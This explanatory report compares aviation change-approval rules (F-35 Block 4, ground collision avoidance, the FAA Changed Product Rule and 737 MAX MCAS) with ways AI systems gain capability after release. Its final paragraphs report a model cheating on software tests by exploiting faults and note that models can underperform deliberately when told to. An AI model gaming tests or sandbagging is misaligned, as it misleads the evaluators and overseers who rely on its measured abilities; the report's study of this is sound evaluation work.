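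Software explains part of the decline. Air Force officials attributed the fall in 2025 to new aircraft that could not perform missions because of software delays, as well as to scarce parts and corrosion. The F-35 programme office also pointed to continuous development, which has left several configurations in service, each with its own parts and maintenance practices. Frequent upgrades can therefore make an aircraft less reliable even if every upgrade works.

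Lockheed Martin also delivers aircraft that do not fully meet the contract, after formally requesting a variance. In March 2025, GAO counted 475 open variances out of 830, some of them 15 years old. They included parts that cracked, corroded or came loose early, problems more directly related to safety than most of the Block 4 record. Officials said most of the variances were low risk but could not produce data to support this.

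### Giving Block 4 its own baseline

GAO's 2025 audit put the cost of Block 4 at $16.5 billion, up from an original $10.6 billion. The programme had not updated the higher figure since 2021. It expected to finish in 2031 at the earliest, five years late, and with fewer capabilities than planned. It had postponed capabilities that need a better engine and dropped others that no longer met the forces' needs. A review that the Pentagon commissioned in 2024 found that many Block 4 capabilities would not reach the fleet until the mid-2030s. TR-3 was about three years late, and all 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

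In 2016 GAO advised the Pentagon to manage Block 4 as a separate programme with its own cost, schedule and performance targets. The Pentagon declined and kept it inside the main F-35 programme, where a serious problem in Block 4 is easy to miss. Block 4's costs have grown by about $6 billion, which is more than half of its original budget but only about 1% of the $485 billion that the Pentagon expects to spend on developing and buying the F-35.

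In December 2023, Congress directed the Pentagon to manage Block 4 and TR-3 together as a major subprogramme with its own targets within the larger programme. The Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the change in March 2024, and officials expected to finish the documents establishing the subprogramme in the autumn of 2025. As of May 2025, they could not give GAO a list of the approved capabilities.

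A new baseline can also hide delays and cuts in scope. If the smaller Block 4 arrives in 2031, it will meet the new schedule despite being five years late by the old one. Officials acknowledged to GAO that the subprogramme does not meet the intent of the original effort. The reduced plan may well be more realistic, but judging it fairly requires comparing it with both baselines.

Outsiders will find that judgement harder to make. GAO finished its next review of F-35 production and modernisation in June 2026, but the Pentagon decided that it contained restricted information and blocked its release, for the first time in more than 20 years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). Congress's defence committees received the review. Britain, which flies the F-35B, had not seen it by September, according to a minister's written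 answer cited in Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026). The latest public figures for Block 4's cost and schedule are therefore those from 2025.

The Pentagon has meanwhile changed how it writes requirements. In August 2025 it abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, under which a council of senior officers reviewed and validated the services' requirements documents. The services now approve most of their own requirements. The council instead ranks the military's most important operational problems, and a new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board connects those problems to the budget.

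This may shorten the wait for a new requirement, and it should make the services less likely to approve requirements nobody intends to fund. It would probably have done little for 30R08, whose delays came from building and testing the software after the requirements were in place. Faster approval could even worsen such delays if it sends more changes to the same few test aircraft.

### Ranked requirements for avoiding the ground

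One addition to the F-35, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, directly concerns safety. It takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. Engineers developed it on a research version of the F-16, an older fighter, over 22 years and more than 2,500 automatic recoveries. In 1995 it saved the research aircraft.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation (Skoog, 2009), explains how automatic ground collision avoidance works. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It also calculates the path of an emergency recovery, in which the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and climbs. If that recovery path is about to run into the ground, the autopilot takes over at the last moment, then returns control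 to the pilot.

The design follows three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: take control only with reasonable certainty that this will not make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

A collision-avoidance system can prevent more collisions if preventing them is its last priority. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that pilots will switch off a system that keeps interfering, and that unnecessary recoveries can distract or disorient them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very cautious system would prevent 99% of collisions when on, but annoys pilots so much that they leave it on for only 60% of their flying. It would prevent about 59% of collisions overall. A system that would prevent 90% when on, and stays on 98% of the time, would prevent about 88%.

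The three requirements, like condition 2 for the 787's batteries, specify results, so they still make sense when engineers replace the computer or move the function to another aircraft. The ranking also settles in advance a conflict that would recur on every new aircraft, between intervening early for safety and waiting so as to leave the pilot alone. Without a ranking, each team could resolve the conflict differently, and a later team might not know why the first had accepted more risk of a crash.

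The F-16 testers chose a measure that transfers well for the same reason. They recorded the number of seconds between the start of a recovery and the moment when it would have been too late. Seconds work better than distance because 300 metres may be ample for a slow aircraft but dangerous for a fast one in a steep dive. The testers began runs with a margin of at least four seconds and gradually reduced it to no less than 1.5.

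As with other performance-based rules, someone still has to decide how to check these requirements, starting with what counts as impeding a pilot. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, engineers developed criteria for nuisance recoveries using a version of the system that pilots triggered themselves. The recovery manoeuvre also has to fit each aircraft's weight, thrust and handling. The F-35 could therefore reuse the F-16's requirements unchanged, but not its test results.

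The F-35 programme added the function in version 30R03 because the services had made it a priority. Fielding on the F-35A began in July 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). The programme office expects the function to prevent more than 26 crashes over the life of the fleet. Updating quickly was valuable because each year of delay would have left pilots without protection that already worked on another aircraft.

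The operational testers did no formal test of 30R03 because, according to DOT&E, it "did not deliver new combat capability". The development team had flight-tested the function and measured it against its requirements. But the software could take control of the aircraft from its pilot, and the rule for deciding what deserved an operational test depended on combat value. When reviewers sort changes by what they add to a product's performance, they can easily give too little attention to a change in what the product may do on its own.

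The F-35A and F-35B received the function in that release, but the F-35C did not. Its testing was unfinished when the programme moved on to version 30R04. In June 2019 a Navy test pilot was still flying an F-35C low over West Virginia to check for false warnings (NAVAIR, *F-35C low level flight over West Virginia*, 2019). The programme was right not to assume that results from the other two versions would apply to the F-35C, which has larger wings. But when a programme keeps to its release schedule before tests are finished, it can leave an aircraft without a safety improvement as well as release a faulty one.

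The Navy now wants automatic ground collision avoidance on older aircraft too. Its fiscal 2026 budget request called it a "significant safety improvement" that could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Super Hornet, the current version of the F/A-18, already has software that warns the pilot of a possible collision with the ground. Making the aircraft act on that warning automatically would require a new software module and new tests.

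## Deciding whether a changed aircraft needs a new approval

The F-35's operational testers chose which software releases to test based on their combat value, whereas the FAA judges changes to civil aircraft by how far the changed aircraft departs from the one it approved. Under the Changed Product Rule (sections 21.101 and 21.19 of the US federal aviation regulations), the extent of the change determines which edition of each safety rule applies and whether the manufacturer can amend its type certificate or must apply for a new one.

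Manufacturers usually prefer to amend an aircraft's existing certificate because, to get a new one, they must show that the whole aircraft meets today's rules, including those on noise and emissions. With an amended certificate, the parts the change does not affect can stay under their old rules, and the manufacturer can reuse the old evidence for them.

### The questions in order

The default is strict. The change, and every area it affects, must meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies. Most of the procedure concerns departures from this default. The steps in the FAA's guidance come down to seven questions:

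1. What is the baseline, and what is changing? The applicant has to include earlier changes whose effects add to the new one.
2. Is the change so extensive that most of the old evidence no longer applies? If so, it is a "substantial" change and the aircraft needs a new type certificate.
3. Will the applicant meet the latest rules anyway? If so, nobody needs to classify the change any further.
4. Which changes belong together?
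5. Is each group of changes "significant"? If not, the old rules can generally stay.
6. If a group is significant, does an exception allow an older edition of any particular rule?
7. Are the resulting rules adequate for the change? If not, the FAA adds later rules or special conditions, even when the change is not significant.

Substantial changes are rare and usually obvious. For small aeroplanes, the guidance lists moving the wing, changing the number of engines and going from subsonic to supersonic flight as examples. These examples help little with hard cases. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), an industry group that the FAA set up to advise it, noted that manufacturers typically treat an aircraft with a new basic layout as a new product without analysing whether the rule requires them to.

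Grouping matters because the FAA judges each group of changes separately. If a manufacturer lengthens the fuselage to carry more passengers, the extra weight and more powerful engines belong in the same group as the longer fuselage, which requires them. New cockpit displays installed at the same time are probably a separate change. A manufacturer could exploit these separate judgments by applying for one large change in small pieces, so the guidance tells applicants to disclose any planned sequence of changes in the first application. If the FAA finds that a later application is part of such a sequence, it reconsiders the whole group's classification.

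A group of changes is automatically significant if any one of these is true:

- The aircraft no longer has the same general configuration, for example because a small aeroplane gets a T-shaped tail.
- It no longer has the same principles of construction, for example because composites replace metal in its primary structure.
- The assumptions used for certification no longer hold, for example because the manufacturer pressurises a cabin that was unpressurised, or fits out a land-based aircraft to operate from water.

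To apply the tests, somebody has to judge when a configuration has changed enough to be a different one. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), records that FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the Changed Product Rule and that some complained of vague guidance.

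### Keeping an older rule

Even when a change is significant, the manufacturer can keep using the old rules for any area the change does not affect. For affected areas, it can ask to use an older edition of the rules if complying with the latest one would be impractical or would not "contribute materially to the level of safety".

The FAA gives the example of an airliner that gets winglets. Installing them adds a few fasteners to the wing's fuel tanks, where the latest rule requires structural protection against lightning. The fasteners have sealed caps, which exceed the old requirement but fall short of the new one. If the manufacturer can show that full compliance would add little safety, the FAA may accept the caps, and the manufacturer must then keep them in the design.

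To show that compliance is impractical, the manufacturer compares the cost of the extra design work and testing with the safety that compliance would add. It cannot count the cost of revising its drawings or cite its small size as a reason.

There is a good argument for these exceptions. The FAA says in the guidance that it "makes little sense to mandate changes to well understood designs" merely to comply with a new standard when their service record is acceptable. An old part with decades of uneventful service may well be safer than a redesigned part with no service record. The argument is weaker when a change elsewhere in the aircraft alters the conditions in which the old part works, because its service record comes from different conditions. Boeing based its estimate for the 787 battery on industrial cells that also had a spotless record, but those cells had been used in different surroundings.

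The US Air Force sorts modifications to its own aircraft in two steps under an airworthiness bulletin, AWB-120. An engineer may raise a modification to a higher level of review but may never lower it. This seems sensible, because budget and schedule pressures mostly push toward less review. It also wastes some effort, because an engineer who can see that a modification is harmless still cannot reduce its review. The precaution depends on the engineer knowing what the modification does, and the FAA's specialists did not fully know what one function of the 737 MAX did.

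### An aircraft with rules from 1967

The 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in June 2012, and the FAA amended the 737's type certificate to include it in March 2017. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, nobody at the FAA doubted that the aircraft qualified for an amended certificate. The changes included larger engines, new winglets and electronically controlled spoilers, but the aircraft still counted as a 737 under the guidance.

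The Boeing 737 MAX's certification basis combines rules dating from 1967, from the date of Boeing's application, and from the 45 years in between. Boeing also chose to meet a few rules that took effect after it applied. About 40 rules had exceptions.

The 1967 regulations had no equivalent of the rule on crew alerting, which covers how an aircraft warns its pilots that something is wrong. The MAX meets some paragraphs of the rule's latest edition and satisfies two others through conditions the FAA recorded for the aircraft. It does not meet the paragraph on limiting the effects of false and nuisance alerts. The aircraft's data sheet did not make clear which paragraphs the MAX met, so the reviewers needed considerable background knowledge to work it out. The data sheet also implied that a related rule, on whether crews can safely use the cockpit equipment, applied to the entire aircraft, when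 Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part.

An older alerting system is not necessarily worse for pilots who have used it for years. The guidance also lets a manufacturer argue that a redesign would make one model unlike the rest of its family, provided the family's service record is good. But this argument tends to get stronger with each generation, because every model that keeps the old system adds to the family that the next model would have to differ from. An exception that was reasonable once can therefore become nearly permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no criteria for deciding when the core of an old design can no longer support the safety improvements in the latest rules.

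### How MCAS grew

The MAX had a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the aircraft might otherwise have failed the handling rules in tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and it extended MCAS to deal with that. The maximum stabiliser movement per activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5.

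The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessment or its list of hazards as MCAS changed. It also found that Boeing had not identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload.

One assumption shows why the larger limit mattered. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an erroneous activation within four seconds, one to recognise it and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. If the rate was the same in both versions, the time MCAS needed to reach its limit was:

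original limit: 0.6 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2.2 seconds

final limit: 2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

With the original limit, the movement from a single activation would have ended before the four seconds were up, so a slower pilot reaction would not have made the problem worse. With the final limit, every second of delay between the fourth and the ninth did make it worse. Raising the limit therefore made the assumption about how fast pilots react critical to safety, although nobody had changed the assumption itself.

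The three-second figure was also poorly supported. The reviewers found no studies behind the FAA's guidance on reaction times, which was written for test pilots who know what failure is coming. The figure goes back at least to a document from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected the event.

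In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAXs crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people. Both accidents appear to have involved an interaction between MCAS and the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

### Two different failures

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule process. The reviewers thought the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors. This criticism concerns the rule itself, so the FAA would have faced the same limits even with perfect information.

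The angle sensors are the clearest example. The rule calls for examining the change and whatever it affects. MCAS depended on the sensors, but Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule gave no reason to examine them. The reviewers recommended that the FAA also examine areas "affecting a change". They also criticised the guidance for treating only large structural changes as substantial, which leaves out changes in software and in what the crew has to do.

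The other failure was that the people who needed the facts about MCAS did not get them. Boeing's information was scattered across many documents, and different groups in the FAA received different pieces. MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification, so the FAA board that evaluates pilot training was not fully aware of it. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. The reviewers accepted delegation in general, but found that the responsible FAA office may have had too few specialists, some of whom had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft.

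For MCAS, the second failure looks like the more direct cause. The reviewers believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, the agency would probably have demanded an issue paper, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations did not address. The existing rules already allowed the FAA to demand one. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. Requiring a new type certificate might have brought a modern alerting system, but anyone working from outdated documents could still have assessed the milder version of MCAS.

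This is a judgement about what would have happened, and the review had only about five months and limited access to some information. It is still a reason to be cautious about remedies that only make more changes count as large, because a modern rule does not help if the people applying it do not know which functions it covers. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the newer rule on equipment that crews use, so nobody assessed it against that rule.

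### Small changes that add up

The committee's 2024 report describes 10% as the historical line between changes that are significant and changes that are not. Suppose a manufacturer increases an aircraft's weight by 9% eight times, and the FAA compares each version only with the one before. No single step crosses the line, but the final weight is:

1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99 times the original

The aircraft has almost doubled in weight, though no single change was significant. The FAA's guidance is meant to prevent this by requiring the applicant to add up all the related changes since the FAA last updated the rules for the affected area. In the agency's example, an applicant proposing a 5% increase in weight after earlier increases of 4% and 3% must treat it as an increase of about 12%.

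How well this works depends on the version that serves as the point of comparison:

| Compared with | Threshold | What eight increases of 9% trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version | 10% | Nothing |
| The last version for which the rules were updated | 10% | A significant change at the second, fourth, sixth and eighth increases |
| The original design | 45% | The threshold is crossed at the fifth increase, when the aircraft is 54% heavier |

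The guidance's method, in the second row, is reasonable for deciding when to update particular rules. It assumes that each significant change brings newer rules, but an exception can prevent this. Applicants are therefore also asked to look back across several generations if the version of a rule applied to the aircraft has never been updated. But the count starts again after each update, so it does not show how much the aircraft differs from the last design that anyone examined as a whole. The 45% in the last row is industry's proposed threshold for new type certificates, though crossing it would not be enough by itself.

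Adding up changes also works only when they are of the same kind, such as two increases in weight. There is no way to sum a heavier engine, a new automatic function and an old warning system, and the problem on the MAX came mostly from a mixture like this. The limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser more than quadrupled during development, far above any 10% threshold, but people were not tracking stabiliser movement.

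### A fixed point of comparison

In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to review the Changed Product Rule with other countries' regulators. It asked them to consider whether to bar amendments to a type certificate after a set time, or when the flight-control system is new or revised. A time limit is easy to enforce, but the age of a certificate is a poor measure of how much an aircraft has changed. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, studied the time limit for the FAA and advised against it after weighing the costs and benefits. It suggested identifying the most safety-critical rules and leaving less room to negotiate over them. The regulators reached similar conclusions.

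The regulators preferred to compare a changed aircraft with a fixed design. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), written by a working group with authorities from the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan, calls this the "reference type design", normally the one that received the original type certificate. To decide whether an aircraft needs a new certificate, the FAA would compare it with that design, however many approved versions came in between. A manufacturer could move the reference to a later design only by showing that the whole aircraft met all the current rules, with no exceptions.

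According to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, people had in practice compared aircraft with the most recent baseline, much as they do when deciding whether a change is significant. Comparing them with a fixed reference would therefore greatly change how the rule works, even though the regulators saw this as its original intent.

The committee was "generally not in favor". It argued that some aircraft already in production are near or past the point at which they would need a new certificate. Their manufacturers might abandon improvements, including safety improvements, because even a modest one could require a complete re-examination. It also argued that no single number measures how much evidence a change invalidates. The Piper Cub, a light aircraft, remained recognisably the same aircraft even though its engines eventually had more than five times the original thrust.

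Both arguments have some force. An owner who fits a stronger engine to an old aeroplane so that it can climb over obstacles more safely should not have to certify the aeroplane from scratch. But the committee proposed very broad exemptions. Its draft of section 21.19 exempts design changes that improve safety, conversions for special uses such as firefighting, and any change for which a manufacturer applies within five years of the new rule. It also exempts "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA", which would let the agency decide case by case how strictly to apply the fixed comparison.

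In place of a single number, the committee proposed five criteria, of which an airliner would have to meet at least three to need a new certificate:

- a different basic layout or overall construction, such as a high wing in place of a low one
- a large change in the size or shape of the airframe, such as a fuselage more than 40% longer
- changes across several systems that extensively alter the aircraft's architecture or the way the crew interacts with it
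- engines that work on a different principle
- an increase of more than 45% in thrust or weight

A combined test is harder to trigger by accident than a single threshold, and it comes closer to measuring how much of the old evidence has become useless. The committee checked its thresholds against past projects. Of its 37 examples of airliner changes that did not count as substantial, three meet enough of the new criteria to need a new certificate. That low number reassures manufacturers that the test would not upset past practice, but the dispute is about whether past practice was right, and this check cannot settle it.

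One example aircraft has 109% more thrust than its reference design, weighs 66% more, and has a 41% longer fuselage and a 40% larger wing. It also has new flight-control functions, a modern cockpit display and electronically controlled spoilers. It meets only two of the five criteria, because the committee regards the changes to its systems as evolutionary. The committee does not name the aircraft, but the description fits the 737 family. A function like MCAS would presumably not meet the systems criterion either, since it changes what one part of the flight controls does without changing the architecture.

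### The 2026 compromise

At the FAA's request, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee returned to the subject in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), submitted in July. The committee still does not endorse the fixed reference, but it describes a compromise in case the FAA goes ahead with it.

The regulators had insisted that a new reference design meet a single edition of the rules, without using older editions for difficult parts. The committee now accepts this, and in return the edition can be the one in force when the manufacturer first applied. This matters because an application to change an airliner is valid for only five years, and newer rules apply if the project takes longer and the change is significant.

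In the committee's example, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 to put a new type of engine on an existing airliner and plans to finish in December 2027, but the project slips by two years. To get the amended certificate, the manufacturer now has to take account of rules that the FAA issued after the original application. It can still use the January 2023 edition for the reference design, as long as the whole aircraft complies.

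This seems a fair exchange. An aircraft that fully meets rules a few years old is a much better point of comparison than one with exceptions going back to 1967, and manufacturers would have a reason to re-examine a whole design before the law required it. Two things could still weaken the proposal. First, one certificate could cover several reference designs, so a manufacturer could keep the same certificate indefinitely by adding new ones. Second, the addendum raises the threshold for a substantial change. The 2016 guidance requires a new certificate when "most" of the existing evidence does not apply to the changed aircraft, but the committee's wording would require one only when "nearly all" of the evidence had to be re-established.

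Of the committee's 23 voting members, 16 agreed with the addendum as written, six agreed with comments or exceptions, one did not vote, and none opposed it. All 23 represented manufacturers, other aviation companies or trade associations, so the vote shows that industry can accept the text but not whether regulators can.

### When assumptions stop holding

The committee also rewrote the definition of "assumptions used for certification" because engineers had found the old one hard to apply consistently, and some thought regulators used it as a "wild card" to classify changes as significant. The new definition covers the operating conditions, configurations, system architectures, behaviours, environments and intended uses under which the manufacturer showed compliance. "Behaviours" and "intended uses" are useful additions for products that are mostly software, since an update can alter both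 without changing any physical part.

The addendum's examples of changes that could invalidate the assumptions include replacing mechanical controls with electronic ones, flying in icing conditions for the first time, reducing the minimum crew, and changing "from manned to autonomous or unmanned operation". The committee's table for helicopters also classifies a change from a piloted to an optionally piloted aircraft as significant. The latest rules then apply to whatever the change affects, but this classification does not by itself require a new type certificate.

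By contrast, an emergency system that lands a helicopter after its pilot becomes incapacitated is not a significant change, because nobody uses it in normal operation. Updates to cockpit software are also normally not significant, provided they do not affect how the crew interacts with the aircraft or need new methods of verification. The committee's reason is that software changes "generally do not introduce new aircraft level hazards". MCAS fits this reasoning poorly, because it was software that pilots were not supposed to notice, yet it created a hazard for the whole aircraft.

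A harder problem is the new definition's test for whether an assumption has failed. Under the committee's 2024 version, an assumption failed if a change introduced new kinds of hazard or was so large that the old methods of showing compliance no longer worked. Under the 2026 version, the change has to create or modify hazards "to the extent that the original compliance approach cannot be reused". A serious new hazard would therefore leave the assumptions formally intact if engineers could analyse it with familiar methods. Boeing analysed MCAS with familiar methods, including the four-second reaction time, so the stricter wording could also have allowed MCAS without a new approval.

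The new test is more useful when a system starts doing a different job, as when the hospital's AI assistant began ordering scans. That change would have met both parts of the definition, because the hazards were new and the hospital could not reuse its old checks.

By July 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, the FAA had not rewritten the Changed Product Rule. The committee was still proposing amendments to the existing text and to the 2016 guidance, and it introduced its compromise with the words "If the FAA proceeds". In September 2024, however, the agency did update its rule on how manufacturers analyse the safety of aircraft systems, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged it to revise quickly. In the committee's example of the delayed airliner, the updated rule would apply in full to the new engine controls, and the manufacturer would seek an exception for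 the existing systems it had adapted to the new engine.

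## How AI systems gain capability after release

The Changed Product Rule takes effect when a manufacturer applies to change an aircraft, but many changes that make an AI system more capable involve no application. A business can connect a released model to new tools, or a user can tell it to work longer on each answer, without asking the developer. The version name often stays the same, so an approval that identifies the system by name may cover a configuration that nobody tested.

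### Routes to new capability

| Route | What changes | Who can do it | Does the version name reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts | The developer, customers if the developer offers it, or anyone if the weights are public | Not always |
| Replacing the model | The whole model inside a product | The developer, or a business that builds on the model | To the business, but often not to its users |
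| Scaffolding and tools | The software around the model, and what the model can act on | Developer, business or user | No |
| More computation per answer | How long the model works on a task | Developer, business or user | No |
| Longer memory | What the system keeps from earlier work | Developer, business or user | No |
| Changed instructions | The text that steers the model | Developer, business or user | No |
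| Loosened safeguards | What the system refuses or blocks | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | No |

A version name identifies, at most, the model that a system uses. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) needed five models that would stay the same throughout the experiment. The plain names of two were aliases, which a provider can redirect to a newer version, so Starace used dated names instead. Google's preview model had no dated name. A hospital could also ask its supplier for a dated name, but that would not prevent changes to the system's tools, memory or instructions.

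Users can often choose how much computation a model uses for each answer. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked OpenAI's newest models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost about 12 cents at the "high" setting and 89 cents at "max", more than seven times as much.

A model's safeguards can also vary while its name stays the same. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Loosening a safeguard teaches the model nothing new, but it adds a capability to the system people use, which is what the hospital approved. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can also weaken safeguards by accident.

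### Compute-equivalent gain

A tool that adds 10 points on a mathematics test and a prompt that adds 10 points on a reading test may not be equally important. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation used in training to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with a new tool as a model trained with C′ does without it, then:

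compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One example is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the model's original training.

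A tool's gain, expressed as an equivalent increase in training computation, depends heavily on the test. If scores on one test rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training computation, a tool that adds 7 points has the same effect as multiplying training computation by 10^0.7, or about 5. If scores on another test rise by 20 points per tenfold increase, the same 7 points are equivalent to multiplying it by only 10^0.35, or about 2.2.

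Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest enhancements, at under 0.01%, would cost less than $5,000. They took their data from other people's papers and were not highly confident in any single estimate. The models are also old now, so the survey is better evidence that cheap improvements can be large than of how large they are today.

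### Gains from scaffolding and tools

More recent studies mostly report test scores. Starace gave five models 139 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model was to try each task three times with each of three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another made it plan first, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

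On the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this. An approver therefore shouldn't assume that outsiders can add less capability to a better model.

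*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites an experiment in which Lin and colleagues tested the parts of an improved scaffold separately. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and tools raised it by 3.3, but the new standing instructions lowered it by 2.3.

A better scaffold is hard to distinguish from one that simply makes the model work longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that has the agent stop and report when it runs into difficulty. Average scores rose on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, with the same model and effort setting. But the scaffold also used more computation, and across the four setups tested, those with higher average scores also had higher average costs. Researchers need to separate the two causes, but the distinction matters less to someone approving the system, because the same named model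 can do more either way.

### Gains from more computation

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of computation in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They used the same simple scaffold to test six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model could use far more tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) than testers usually allow. It could also submit several answers, and the software summarised earlier work when a run grew too long.

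| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
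| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each average gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the limit rose. TerminalBench looks much more sensitive to computation on this measure than its raw gain suggests, because its new limit was only 1.4 times the usual one. Extrapolating from such a small increase makes the figure rough, but the news site The Decoder reports AISI results that support the same conclusion, with success on software tasks rising by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a real exception. Using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference there, so a setting that makes a system much better at mathematics may not improve its medical answers.

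These are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The study also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could achieve, since attackers can often see whether an attempt has worked, but it overstates how well a product performs when its user sees only the final answer.

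*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before.

### Abilities that the first tests missed

Users or later testers sometimes discover abilities that the original evaluation did not draw out, even though nobody has changed the system. Researchers call the difference between the abilities found originally and those found later an elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about "a testing configuration" unless it describes how testers drew those capabilities out.

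Token limits during testing are one common reason a system seems to gain capability after release. A simulated company network that AISI calls The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. According to AISI, no model broke in with a budget below 30 million tokens. If testers had stopped every run at 10 million, they would have recorded only failures, and the ability would have seemed to appear later, when somebody allowed a longer run. Token limits cut off the longest tasks first, and those are often the tasks an approver worries about most.

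McFadyen and colleagues found that low budget limits in tests can understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, because newer models make better use of a large budget. An approver who repeats last year's test exactly, to keep the comparison fair, may therefore underestimate how much an update has added. Testing both versions of the model across a range of budgets would avoid this, but it costs more.

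Testers may also receive the wrong version. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version with the same name had completed it in 6 of 10 and solved a second network that had defeated every earlier model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities. But *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic had already given the stronger version to selected organisations on 7 April. Some published scores therefore came from a weaker model than the one those organisations had.

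The difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10 is weak evidence by itself, because two versions that each succeeded in about half of their attempts would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The second network and Epoch AI's comparison across about fifteen benchmarks are better evidence that the April version was stronger.

A model's behaviour during a test can also spoil the measurement. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating, such as exploiting faults in the test, than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them all as failures could hide real ability, while counting them as successes would credit the model with work it had not done. Deliberate underperformance would be harder to correct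 for. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform deliberately when told to, but its published overview reported no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

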